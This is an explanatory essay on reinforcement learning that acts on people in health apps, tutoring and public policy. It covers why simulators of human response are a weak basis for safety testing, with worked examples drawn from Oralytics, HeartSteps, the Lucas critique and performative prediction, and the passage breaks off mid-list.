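# Reinforcement learning on people in healthcare, education and public policy: why simulated human responses are unreliable for safety testing

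## What reinforcement learning does when the environment is people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that score well. The method produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, and engineers have since tried it on robots, data centres and power networks. Researchers also use it on people, in systems that time health messages, choose a pupil's next exercise, suggest treatments or search for better public policies.

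Most of this trial and error takes place in a simulator, a computer model of whatever the program will later act on. When the program will act on a patient, a class or a population, the simulator has to predict how people respond. Developers then rely on the same predictions when they use the simulator to check that the finished system is safe. The predictions are often poor, and they tend to be worst for courses of action that nobody has yet tried on people, which training is likely to find.

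### A tooth-brushing app in the terms of the field

Oralytics is a phone app that comes with a sensor-equipped electric toothbrush. An hour before the user's usual morning and evening brushing, the app decides whether to send a prompt. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) lists prompts that offer a gift to the user or to a favourite charity, give feedback on earlier brushing, or teach something about dental care. Each user keeps the app for ten weeks, so it makes 140 decisions per user. In a clinical trial that ended in July 2024, 79 people used it.

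The *state* is the situation at the moment of decision. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) describes the state in Oralytics as the time of day (morning or evening), the user's recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and the user's recent app activity. The *action* is whether to send a prompt. The *reward* is the score that follows. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) starts with the seconds of brushing minus the seconds of pressing too hard, and caps the result at 180 so that over-brushing would not increase the reward. A user who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them produces a reward of 110.

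A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose an action from what it observes. (For government policy, "public policy" or "rule" is the safer term.) The Oralytics policy gives a probability of sending a prompt, which rises with the evidence that a prompt helps in the observed state.

The *dynamics* are the way the state changes after each action. Some changes are bookkeeping, such as adding one to the count of recent prompts when the system sends a prompt. The rest depend on human behaviour, such as whether the prompt leads to better brushing that night, or whether ten prompts in a week lead the user to swipe away the eleventh.

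An action can do good now and damage later, so reinforcement learning usually maximises a sum of rewards over time, and *discounting* sets how much the later ones count. The developer picks a number γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies each successive reward by one more factor of γ, so the total is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) interpret γ as giving the system an effective planning horizon of 1/(1−γ) decisions. With γ at 13/14, the horizon is 14 decisions, or one week of brushing, and a second of good brushing a week from now counts about a third as much as one today.

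Oralytics does not plan ahead in this way. Its algorithm is a variant of the *contextual bandit*, a simple form of reinforcement learning that picks each action for its immediate expected reward. Trella and colleagues expected the data to be too sparse and noisy to estimate how a prompt today affects the user's state tomorrow, so they added a penalty to the reward instead. Sending a prompt lowers the reward if the user has had prompts at more than roughly 80% of recent decision times, or more than roughly 50% if the user already brushes well. The algorithm's only information about people tiring of messages comes from these thresholds, which experts chose, and from the sizes of the penalties, which the team set by testing them in a simulator.

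The toothbrush measures brushing time and pressure, but it can't detect a toothache, a run of night shifts or irritation with the phone. Such things are *hidden state*, meaning that they affect how the person responds but the system has at best indirect signs of them.

The last distinction is when the system learns. In *online learning*, the system updates its policy during deployment, using the responses of the people it acts on. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe how Oralytics updated its policy every Sunday morning using all participants' data up to that point. In *offline learning*, the developer works out a policy before deployment from *logged data*, which are records of states, actions and outcomes under an earlier policy. An online learner has to explore, which in these settings means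 taking some actions on people mainly to find out what those actions do.

### Why developers train and test in simulators

One reason is the number of interactions required. Jeen (2024) notes in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that hard problems typically take billions of interactions to solve. The racing program Gran Turismo Sophy drove for more than 45,000 hours in a video game, making ten decisions a second, or about 1.6 billion in total. The whole Oralytics trial could supply 11,060 decisions (79 × 140).

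Safety is another reason to use simulation. An untrained program starts out making bad choices, which can't harm a simulated patient. Simulation can also help detect rare harms. Suppose a policy causes one user in a thousand to give up brushing. A trial with 79 participants would have more than a 90% chance of including no such person. A simulator can run a hundred thousand users overnight, but this helps only if simulated users give up for the same reasons as real ones.

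Engineers who work on aircraft and driverless cars have the clearest answer to what a safety test in a simulator should show. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, begin with a safety property, a precise statement of what must not happen, such as that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The tester then subjects the system to disturbances to find a sequence that leads to a failure, to find the most likely such sequence, or to estimate the overall probability of failure. A system counts as safe if an adequate search finds no failure, or if the estimated probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold. Corso and colleagues describe that estimate as important for certification.

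For the brushing app, a failure might be a regular brusher stopping for a week, and the disturbances are the user's reactions to the prompts. The failure probability is how often that harm occurs. Separate estimates for young and old users, or for good and poor brushers, show who is harmed, and the sequences of events that end in failure show the conditions under which it happens.

The simulator must meet different requirements for each of these aims. To reveal a failure, it only needs to be able to produce the behaviour in question. If simulated users quit after a burst of prompts, a developer can check whether real ones do. To estimate a probability, simulated people must behave that way *as often* as real people. Relying on a clean result requires still more of the simulator, because a reaction it lacks cannot appear in the test, however many runs the tester makes. A crude simulator can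 therefore help developers find problems even when it cannot show that there are none.

### Where the physics is known

Power grids come close to the ideal case. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes how programs for running them train in simulators that encode the physics of power flow. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, also uses that physics to check each action before it takes effect. A separate module computes how the action would change the load on every line, and vetoes it if any line would exceed its thermal limit. In runs of at most 200 steps under ordinary conditions, the learned policy lasted 164 steps on average without the module and 188 with it. When Malik forced a line out of service, the policy without the module typically failed within 50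 steps.

All of this happened in simulation, and the module made its forecasts with the same simulator Malik used for the test, so the results assume that the simulator's physics is correct. That is a small assumption for power flow. Even so, Malik reports that deployment on real grids remains limited because safety requirements are strict and rare disturbances still disrupt learned policies.

The grid's equations treat people much like the weather, as an outside disturbance that the controller's choice of line does not affect. People switch on ovens and heaters, and demand goes up. In the brushing app, the user's reaction to the action *is* the dynamics. No module can compute in advance whether one more prompt will make someone delete the app, so the app can have nothing comparable to Malik's veto.

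Gran Turismo Sophy had to learn both how cars behave and how other drivers behave. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained it in the same game it would race in, so the cars behaved identically in training and in competition. Alone on the track, it was faster than 95% of human players within a day or two, and it eventually beat the best of them. Dealing with other drivers was harder. A program that had raced only against copies of itself would run into the back of humans, who might brake a fraction of a second earlier into a difficult corner. Racing etiquette was also hard to specify. The more precisely the team tried to model who was to blame for a collision, the more aggressive the stewards found the resulting driving, so the team eventually penalised every collision, regardless of fault.

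In July 2021 four of these programs lost to four top Japanese players by 86 points to 70. In October they won the rematch by 104 to 52. Between the races Wurman and colleagues improved the mix of training opponents, but they also enlarged the network and adjusted the rewards, so the change in score does not isolate the effect of better opponents. In separate experiments, training against only the game's built-in drivers made the program too aggressive, and training against an aggressive opponent made it less competitive. The policy's behaviour depended on the opponents used in place of people. The setting was also forgiving, because the humans wanted to win, followed a rulebook and could race again with nobody hurt. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes a later program that learned to drive from the car's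 own camera view and also raced inside the game.

### How well can anyone model the dynamics?

In *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert proposes that applications should face more oversight when the systems they act on are harder to model. Power systems are relatively easy to model because Maxwell's equations describe them, and engineers can rule out in advance actions that would cause a blackout. Medical treatment is harder to model because the biology of the body is much less well understood.

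Lambert's example rests on biology alone, and human behaviour makes modelling harder still. Medicine partly understands how a drug acts on the body, but a patient may also skip doses when the side effects start. In teaching, the state that matters most is what the pupil has understood, which a tutoring program can only infer from answers that may be guesses. A public rule can often be tried on only one population, whose members respond to one another as well as to the rule. Transport also seems harder to model than Lambert suggests, because drivers choose their own routes. Lambert rates it as easy on the grounds that routing amounts to finding a path through a network.

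Lambert also co-wrote a later paper that gives the test a more practical form. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) see considerable benefits in reinforcement learning where designers can measure the important signals, the system has a rich enough choice of actions, and the dynamics do not depend too much on things nobody measures. The brushing app does well on the first condition, because its sensors time brushing to the nearest second, but badly on the third.

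### Two difficulties, and why people sharpen both

Gazi and colleagues trace the gap between research successes and practical use to two recurring difficulties. First, the system has little opportunity to interact with the real environment or a faithful simulator of it. Second, the environment changes so much between deployments that developers have to revise the system. Their contrasting case is Gran Turismo Sophy, which had neither difficulty.

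People, unlike machines, can leave, which makes interaction with them scarce. A badly timed message lowers one reward and may also lead the user to remove the app, which ends both the data from that person and any benefit to them. People also differ, so one person's responses are an uncertain guide to another's. Oralytics dealt with this by pooling all users' data into a single shared policy, which speeds up learning but shifts what each user receives towards what suits the average user.

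Change between deployments is easiest to see in HeartSteps, a phone-based programme of walking suggestions that Gazi and colleagues use as their case study. The first deployment was for sedentary adults in the US Midwest, the second and third for adults with raised blood pressure in the Northwest, and the fourth for adults with obesity in the Southwest. The team also dropped suggestions that did not work, added sensors and redefined its target outcome. Schools likewise change their curricula. Grids also differ from one another, but the same equations hold in all of them, and Malik could train a policy on a small test grid and run it on a much larger one without retraining.

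Old data can still be useful. The first HeartSteps deployment sent suggestions at random, with fixed odds of 60 to 40, and its records helped the team choose the variables and starting assumptions for the second. But the two difficulties compound each other. The natural remedy for scarce interaction is a simulator, and a simulator of people has to be built largely from records of earlier people. Every change in the population, the technology or the treatment makes those records a worse guide.

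Sometimes the records don't show how people respond to the intervention. Trella and colleagues built their test simulator for Oralytics from the toothbrushing data of 13 people, none of whom had received any messages. The team therefore had to assume how people would react to them, even though messages are the one thing the app controls.

A *human-response simulator* is a model that generates simulated human reactions to a system's actions. Developers build it from data on how people have behaved, then train and test a policy in it. A field trial then tests the policy with real people. Only then can anyone measure the *simulation-to-reality gap*, the difference between how the policy performs in the simulator and how it performs with real people. Oversight comes last, but it also covers choices made at the start. Gilbert and colleagues propose Reward Reports, in which designers would record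 what they chose to observe and reward before anyone uses the system.

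## How simulators of human response are built and what their data leave out

Developers can build simulated people from a theory of how people learn or behave, or from records of how they have behaved. In practice these approaches overlap, because a theory usually determines the form of the equations and records supply the numbers in them. A newer option is to have a language model play the patient or pupil.

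### Starting from a theory

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1995, is a small theory of learning. Tutoring programs use it to estimate whether a pupil has mastered a skill, such as adding fractions. At any moment the pupil either knows the skill or does not, and four probabilities describe everything else. Plausible values might be:

- 0.3 that the pupil already knows the skill before the first exercise
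- 0.1 that a pupil who does not know it learns it from one exercise
- 0.2 that a pupil who does not know it guesses the right answer
- 0.1 that a pupil who knows it slips and answers wrongly

The computer first draws a random number to determine whether the simulated pupil knows the skill. It then generates an answer to each exercise. The answer is right with probability 0.9 if the pupil knows the skill and 0.2 if not. After each answer, a pupil who does not know the skill has a 0.1 chance of learning it. The tutoring policy receives only the answers.

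The tutor uses the same four numbers to estimate from a pupil's answers whether the pupil knows the skill. Suppose the first answer is right. The chance that the pupil knew the skill and did not slip is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that the pupil did not know it and guessed is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The probability that the pupil knew the skill is therefore 0.27/0.41, or 0.66. The pupil may also have learned the skill from the exercise, which raises the estimate to 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.69.

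Now suppose the second answer is wrong. The probability that the pupil knows the skill but slips is 0.69 × 0.1 = 0.069, and the probability that the pupil doesn't know it and fails to guess is 0.31 × 0.8 = 0.248. The estimate drops to 0.069/0.317 = 0.22, and the chance of learning from the exercise raises it to 0.30, where it started. Three right answers in a row would have raised the estimate to 0.98, and a tutor with a threshold of 0.95 would have moved on to the next skill.

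The theory assumes that pupils never forget, so one who learns the skill in September still has it in June. (The psychologist Richard Atkinson's 1972 model for teaching German vocabulary allowed for forgetting by including a "temporarily learned" state from which a word could drop back to unlearned.) The theory also leaves out effort and boredom. It treats the fortieth exercise of the evening as teaching as well as the first, so in a simulator built on it, an extra exercise can waste time but never discourage a pupil. If an older sister supplies the answer, the estimate rises as if the pupil had worked it out. A developer can add any of these factors, but a wrong answer looks the same in the records whether the pupil forgot, stopped trying or never knew.

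Medicine has stronger theories for some parts of the body. The UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes is a set of equations that clinical experts wrote and checked against data from 32 people, and US regulators accept it as a substitute for some trials. The equations describe what the body does with sugar and insulin, but whether the patient skips lunch or forgets a dose has to be specified separately.

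A simulator built on a theory can also determine a test's result in advance. Virtu-ALS, a program for training junior staff in emergency care, marks any decision that breaks the standard protocol as a mistake and does not carry it out. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (2021) calls this confirmation bias. A learning algorithm that trains in Virtu-ALS can at best rediscover the protocol. The program is a decent benchmark for comparing algorithms, since the right answer is known beforehand, but it can't show whether another treatment would work better.

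### Fitting a model to records

The other way to build a simulator starts with logged data. The developer splits each person's record into steps, each with a state, an action and the state that followed, and fits a statistical model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. To simulate a person, the computer starts from some state, uses the policy to choose an action, draws the next state from the model's prediction, and repeats.

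GYMIC, a simulator of patients with sepsis, was built from intensive-care records from one hospital in Boston. Each state is a list of 46 numbers about the patient. Each action is one of 25 dose combinations, pairing one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. A neural network learned from the records, without a written theory of sepsis, to predict the next state from the ones before it. The simulation runs until the patient leaves intensive care or dies.

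The choice of model matters most when the next group of people differs from the previous one. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, compared several kinds of simulator for HeartSteps, the programme of walking suggestions. One was a linear equation for the next hour's steps. Two were resamplers, which find a similar moment in the old records and copy what came next. Their own was a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a plausible week of hourly step counts remains. They trained it on data from 1,507 people who wore activity trackers and received no suggestions, then adjusted it using data from the roughly one hundred participants in the second and third HeartSteps deployments.

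Each simulator's score measured how far its simulated days were from real ones, so lower scores were better. When the target group resembled the people in the training records, the better resampler scored 9.65 and the diffusion model scored 10.22. On the fourth deployment, in southern California after the start of the pandemic, the same resampler came last with 10.81. The diffusion model scored 8.34, close to the 8.30 that real data from that deployment scored when compared with itself.

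Part of that success came from a language model's forecast. Before simulating the fourth deployment, Xu and colleagues gave the model the location and entry criteria and asked it to predict how the new group's walking would be spread over the day. It correctly placed more of the walking late in the day but missed an early-morning peak. They then shifted the simulator's output towards this forecast. The result suggests that a simulator can be adapted to a new population without data from that population, at least for a pattern as regular as the daily timing of walking.

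### Hidden state, differences between people, and coverage

A fitted model can use only what somebody recorded, and activity trackers record steps but not motivation, stress or trust in the programme. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, wanted their algorithm to account for the burden of too many suggestions. No sensor measures that burden, so they used a running count of suggestions instead. At each of the five daily decision times, the algorithm multiplies the count by 0.95 and adds one if the person has had a suggestion since the last decision time. This is a sensible substitute, but two people with the same count may feel very differently about the next message.

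Hidden state causes a further problem, called confounding, if past decision-makers could see it and acted on it. For example, a nurse may call patients who sound low without recording their mood. A model fitted to the records then can't separate the effect of the call from that of the low mood.

Each person also supplies little data. The first Oralytics simulator drew on ROBAS 2, an earlier toothbrush study that followed 32 people for 28 days. That gives 56 possible brushing sessions per person, but people skipped about 38% of them. The remaining 35 or so are all there is for estimating how one person's brushing depends on the time of day, whether it is a weekend, and how they brushed the day before. Fitting a single model to everybody eases this shortage but makes the simulated people too alike.

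To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues took a habit, such as the average length of a person's active spells, and divided its spread among simulated people by its spread among real ones. A perfect simulator would score 1. On the fourth deployment, the linear equation scored 0.03 and the two resamplers 0.07. The diffusion model, which also used each participant's answers to a questionnaire, scored 0.31, so even the best simulator lost more than two-thirds of the variety. This is a serious loss for safety testing because the people a policy harms may be the unusual ones. It can also mislead a developer deciding how much data to pool across users, because pooling works better when users are similar.

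*Coverage* is the extent to which the logged data contain the situations and actions that a new policy would produce. It's poor for almost any policy that acts repeatedly. Oralytics makes 14 yes-or-no decisions a week, which allows 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible weekly sequences of prompts. The whole trial contained 790 person-weeks, so even if every sequence had been different, it would have included less than 5% of the possible ones. Records of ordinary practice cover a narrower range, because doctors and teachers mostly repeat what they already do. Any simulator has to fill the gaps with an assumption, for instance that only the number of recent prompts matters, not their order.

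Jeen warns that simulators learned from data can be "pathologically incorrect" outside the data used to train them. This happened with GYMIC, the sepsis simulator. Some treatments occurred only a few times in the Boston records, and each time the patient happened to recover. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* reports that in GYMIC these treatments became "silver bullets" that guarantee a good outcome, while in real life they are risky and may be very harmful. GYMIC's developers tried representing the patient's state differently, but the problem remained. They also proposed rewarding low doses, which pushes a policy back towards cautious practice but doesn't show what the rare treatments do.

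### Two models that fit equally well

An invented example shows why a good fit is not enough. For a year, a toothbrushing app has sent a reminder after every evening the user missed brushing, and at no other time. In the logs, people brush on 60% of evenings after a miss and on 80% of evenings after they brushed.

Two developers each fit a model to these logs. In the first model reminders encourage people, and in the second reminders irritate them. The last two columns give the chance of brushing tonight.

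| Previous evening | Reminder tonight? | In the logs | Reminders encourage | Reminders irritate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Yes | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Missed | No | Never happened | 40% | 70% |
| Brushed | Yes | Never happened | 90% | 70% |
| Brushed | No | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Both models match the logs perfectly, but they lead to opposite policies. Let *b* be the long-run share of evenings on which people brush. If the app always sends a reminder, the first model gives *b* = 0.9*b* + 0.6(1 − *b*), so *b* settles at about 86%. The same calculation for the second model gives 67%. If the app never sends a reminder, the first model predicts 67% and the second 78%. The old rule produces 75% in both. A developer who trusts the first model will therefore switch to always sending reminders and expect brushing to rise from 75% to 86%. If the second model is correct, brushing will fall to 67%.

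Collecting more logs under the old rule does not help tell the two models apart. Statisticians compare models by the probability each assigns to the data, which here is a product with one factor for each evening. Both models assign the same probability to each evening that the old rule can produce, so the ratio between the products is exactly 1 however many evenings are logged. Holding back part of the logs as a test set fails for the same reason. More logs would make the 60% and 80% estimates more precise but would add no data to the two empty rows.

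If the app instead tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to send the reminder, all four rows fill up. Among 100 evenings that follow a miss and have no reminder, the first model predicts brushing on about 40 and the second on about 70. If the evenings are independent, chance would typically move either count by about five, so a few hundred evenings in all would almost certainly distinguish the two models. The coin tosses also keep hidden moods from biasing the comparison, because they do not depend on how the user feels.

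Randomising reminders one evening at a time yields little data on the tenth reminder in a row, because a fair coin produces ten in a row in only about one of every thousand ten-evening periods. A team that plans to use a policy with long runs of messages needs data that include some of them.

Like the two toy models, full-size simulators can match people's behaviour closely while it remains uncertain whether they match people's response to suggestions. Xu and colleagues judged their simulators on five measures, all of which concern walking patterns and none of which tests how people react to a suggestion. When they used a version fitted to the fourth deployment to simulate weeks with and without the usual suggestions, weekly steps differed by only about 0.02%. They attribute this small difference to the HeartSteps programme, whose effect they consider close to zero, rather than to the simulator.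 But they also say they cannot guarantee that the simulator recovers true causal effects, even though the trials behind it were randomised, because of how the action enters the model.

### Building a test bed from an earlier study

Before a trial of a learning algorithm, the team usually needs to choose between several versions of it, and the trial's rules forbid changing the algorithm once people have enrolled. So the team builds a *test bed*, a set of simulators that runs each version through many simulated trials. The team builds these simulators using data from whichever earlier study is most similar to the planned trial.

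HeartSteps had good data for building a simulator because its first deployment, which followed 37 people for 42 days, made suggestions at random and recorded how people responded to the same action that the algorithm would later control. To avoid testing the algorithm on the data used to set it up, Liao and colleagues split the participants into three groups, used two to set the algorithm's starting assumptions and adjustable settings, built the simulator from the third, and then rotated the groups.

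The match between the source data and the planned study is often looser. MiWaves is an app for reducing cannabis use among young adults, and *reBandit* (2024) describes a planned study of 120 people with 60 decision points each. Its test bed was built from SARA, a study of 70 people with one decision point a day for 30 days. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) says the team chose SARA because its participants were in a similar age group, 18 to 25. But SARA tested ways to keep people filling in surveys about their substance use, not ways to reduce that use.

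*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* describes how the Oralytics team dealt with earlier records that contained no messages, and recommends the method to others with the same problem.

The team first built a base model of brushing without messages. A single model for all 32 people in ROBAS 2 produced too little variation between people and from day to day, so the team fitted three types of model to each person and kept the one that best predicted that person's brushing times. Each type has one part for whether the person brushes and another for how long. The team then compared simulated brushing with the real records. The simulated people missed 40% of sessions, compared with 38% in the study. When they did brush, they averaged 131 seconds, compared with 138 in the study. These checks test only the part of the simulator for which data existed.

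The second step was to *impute* the effect of a message, that is, to fill in the missing value with a plausible one. Experts on the team expected a message to matter no more than ordinary influences such as the time of day or the previous day's brushing. So the team took the average strength of those influences in the fitted models and used it as the strength of a message. For versions in which people respond differently, they drew each person's effect at random around that average, with a spread based on how much the effects of the ordinary influences varied from person to person. The simulated effects of messages therefore come from data about influences such as weekends and the time of day, not from data about messages.

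Third, the team varied the simulator to reflect its concerns. Brushing habits either drifted over the study or stayed stable, and the effects of messages were either the same for everyone or different for each person, which made four versions. The team ran 100 simulated trials of each candidate algorithm in each version. A simple linear model that pooled everyone's data performed best in all four. With stable habits and effects that differed by person, it averaged 101 seconds of brushing per session, against 97 for the same model run separately for each user. Agreement across versions is the strongest evidence this kind of test bed can provide, and it supports a choice between designs much better than it supports a forecast of how much people will benefit. The team cautioned that the four versions might be too similar to show where the candidates differ.

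In an early experiment, Trella and colleagues used ROBAS 2 both to build the simulator and to set the algorithm's starting assumptions, so the algorithm hardly needed to learn anything to do well. Liao and colleagues had avoided this problem. For the next test bed, Trella and colleagues kept ROBAS 2 for the starting assumptions but built the simulator from ROBAS 3, the study of 13 people. Those people missed 48% of their sessions, so the new simulated users were also worse brushers than the earlier ones.

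This second test bed added a rule for users who tire of messages. Once a user had received too many, later messages kept 80%, half or none of their effect, depending on which of three settings the team used. The effect returned a week later if messages had become less frequent. Algorithms with no penalty for frequent messages did worst in all three settings. The design nearly guaranteed this result, because the simulated users tired at the same thresholds where the penalty began. The test also could not show whether real people tire at those thresholds or recover in a week.

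The simulator also ruled out some kinds of harm. Trella and colleagues believed that a message could not worsen the brushing session that followed it, and wrote the equations so that it never did. Sending too many messages could, at worst, make them ineffective. No simulated user brushed less out of annoyance or deleted the app, so the tests could not reveal either harm.

Data from the app itself can replace some of these assumptions. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) describes a later Oralytics simulator that was built from the app's pilot phase and also models whether people open the app. This mattered in the trial because, as Trella and colleagues explain, a phone downloads its new schedule of prompts only when the user opens the app. Someone who ignores the app for a week keeps getting prompts from an old schedule, even if the algorithm has learned more since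 then.

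## How people change their behaviour when a policy changes

A simulator that predicts people's behaviour accurately under one policy can be wrong about the same people when the policy changes. Suppose a toothbrushing app has sent each user two prompts a week for a year, and a careful experiment shows that each prompt adds 0.08 brushing sessions. The team builds a simulator in which every prompt adds 0.08 sessions and uses it to train a policy that chooses how many prompts to send each week, from none to 14 (one for each session). More prompts always produce more brushing in this simulator, so the trained policy sends 14, and the team expects 14 × 0.08 = 1.12 extra sessions a week.

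Real users get used to prompts and then tire of them. When the app sends *n* prompts a week, each prompt adds 0.10 − 0.01*n* sessions. At two prompts a week, each adds 0.08 sessions, so the team's measurement was correct. At 14 prompts a week, each reduces the number of sessions by 0.04.

| Prompts a week | True effect of each prompt | Simulator's forecast (sessions a week) | True result (sessions a week) |
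|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.08 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| 5 | +0.05 | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 0.00 | +0.80 | 0.00 |
| 14 | −0.04 | +1.12 | −0.56 |

The best choice is five prompts, which adds 0.25 sessions. The trained policy costs users 0.56 sessions instead.

Small changes to the old policy would hardly have exposed the mistake. At three prompts, the simulator forecasts 0.24 extra sessions and the true figure is 0.21, a gap of 0.03. If users brush at 60% of their 14 weekly sessions, one person's weekly count varies by about 1.8 by chance. Reducing the random error in the average to 0.03 would take about 3,700 person-weeks of data, and the whole Oralytics trial produced 790. At 14 prompts, the gap is 1.68 sessions, which 30 person-weeks of data would be enough to detect, but by then the app is already annoying its users.

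### Habituation, strategy and the behaviour of other people

The example describes *habituation*, in which a repeated prompt loses its effect. A simulator can include it if the state records how many prompts the person has had recently and that number varies enough in the data. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the current state sufficiently summarises the past, and Gilbert and colleagues list this assumption among the sources of unintended risk. The form of the equation also limits which effects a simulator can predict. In the Oralytics test simulators, too many messages could at worst stop working, so a simulator of that kind could not have predicted the loss at 14 prompts.

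*Disengagement*, in which people leave altogether, biases the data from those who stay. If 5% of users delete the app each week, about 60% are left after ten weeks. Those who remain probably mind the prompts least, so their average response can rise even while the programme is failing.

A *strategic response* requires some understanding of the policy's rule. A pupil who notices that wrong answers lead to easier exercises can start giving wrong answers on purpose. Counting past exercises won't help a simulator predict this, because the pupil is responding to how the policy chooses them. Two policies that have so far set identical exercises can produce different behaviour if pupils understand only one of them.

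Finally, people adjust to one another. A rent subsidy for a hundred tenants makes them better off, but the same subsidy for every tenant in a city may push up rents. Norms can also shift, as when people stop contributing to a common fund because others have stopped. With a contagious disease, each person's risk depends on what everyone else does. A small trial can measure each participant's response accurately without detecting these effects.

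### Lucas and the models that forecast well

Economists faced this problem long before anyone trained a policy in a simulator. By the early 1970s they were using large statistical models of national economies to forecast the next few quarters and to compare public policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas accepted that the forecasts were good but argued that the policy comparisons were meaningless.

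The standard method modelled next period's economy as a function of this period's economy, the government's actions, random shocks and a set of fixed numbers, θ. Economists estimated θ from past data, then simulated the economy under a different series of government actions. But θ summarises the decisions of households and firms, such as how much of an extra pound they spend, and those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do. If the government adopts a different rule, people's expectations change, and θ changes with them. Lucas therefore proposed writing it as θ(λ), where λ describes the government's rule. Likewise, the 0.08 in the brushing example was correct only for a rule of two prompts a week.

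Lucas argued that even a perfect estimate of the old θ gives wrong answers about a new rule, so better data from the old rule does not help. Forecasters could still do well because they kept adjusting their equations to recent errors. That works when θ drifts slowly, but it does not predict how θ will move when the government changes the rule.

Lucas's tax example shows how large the error can be. An investment tax credit reduces the price of a new machine. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect on investment by treating each change in the credit as permanent. But governments often offer such credits temporarily to stimulate a weak economy, and firms know this. If a 10% credit is permanent, a machine priced at 100 costs 90 both this year and next, so a firm has little reason to hurry. If the credit is about to end, the firm will pay 100 if it waits until next year, so it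 has a reason to buy now.

In Lucas's model, introducing the credit raises the stock of machines that firms want by an amount proportional to

1 + *r* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − *δ*).

Here *r* is the cost of capital, which Lucas set at 0.14, and *δ* is the share of a machine that wears out each year, 0.15. The probability that the credit will be available next year is *p* if it is available now and *q* if it is not. A credit that firms never expected and now think permanent has *q* = 0 and *p* = 1, which gives 0.29. A credit that lasts one year and returns after an average of five has *q* = 0.2 and *p* = 0, which gives 1.31, an effect about 4.5 times as large. In the extreme case of frequent credits that never last, the effect is about seven times as large. Lucas assumed that firms adjust completely within a year, and he thought a more realistic delay would reduce the 4.5 somewhat. Unlike the brushing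 simulator, the standard method here underestimates the policy's effect.

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his version, a seller who sees the price of her goods rise can't immediately tell whether demand for them has grown or all prices are rising. If everyone expects 2% inflation and it reaches 4%, sellers mistake part of the rise for extra demand and produce more. A simulator built on the steady relationship between inflation and output in past records forecasts higher output for as long as inflation stays at 4%. But the extra output disappears once people expect 4%.

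He argued that responses to public policy become predictable when the government follows a stable rule that people understand, because then the economist and the public are forecasting the same thing. Policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". It is hard to give people a stable rule they understand when a neural network computes the policy and an algorithm revises it every week.

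Economists have since tried to build people's response to policy changes into their simulations. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes a method for letting expectations adjust inside existing models and tests it on two models of the US economy. How much the problem matters in a given case is an empirical question. Keynesian economists disputed that it explained why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s, and generally looked for other causes. The argument covers only people who look ahead. Someone who has stopped noticing a phone's buzz has not revised any expectations about the app, but the simulator's predictions of their behaviour become unreliable all the same.

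### Predictions that change what they predict

A more recent theory drops the assumption that people respond rationally. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution *D*, meaning a fixed set of probabilities for the different outcomes. Here the distribution depends on the model in use, so deploying model *m* produces outcomes from *D*(*m*).

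A model can then be good in two ways. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest error of any model on the data that results from its own deployment, so retraining on that data doesn't change it. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the data that would result from deploying that candidate.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but loans are easier to picture. Suppose a bank predicts that the fraction of risky borrowers who will default is 0.5 + *s*, and sets their interest rate accordingly. The fraction who actually default is 0.7 + 0.2*s*. For safe borrowers, the predicted fraction is 0.5 − *s* and the actual fraction is 0.3 − 0.2*s*. If the bank starts at *s* = 0, it sees 70% of risky borrowers default and retrains the model to *s* = 0.2. Then 74% default, so it retrains to *s* = 0.24, and further rounds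 bring *s* to 0.25. The model is then stable, because the bank predicts that 75% of risky borrowers will default and 75% do.

The optimal model has *s* = 1/3. It predicts that 83% of risky borrowers will default, and 77% do. Its predictions are off by more than six percentage points, yet its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes the outcomes less uncertain. A bank that cared only about this measure of error would choose the model that causes more risky borrowers to default. A low error is therefore weak evidence that a system is good for the people it acts on.

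Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues give a condition that involves three quantities:

- *ε* measures how far the distribution of outcomes can move for a given change in the model.
- *β* limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change.
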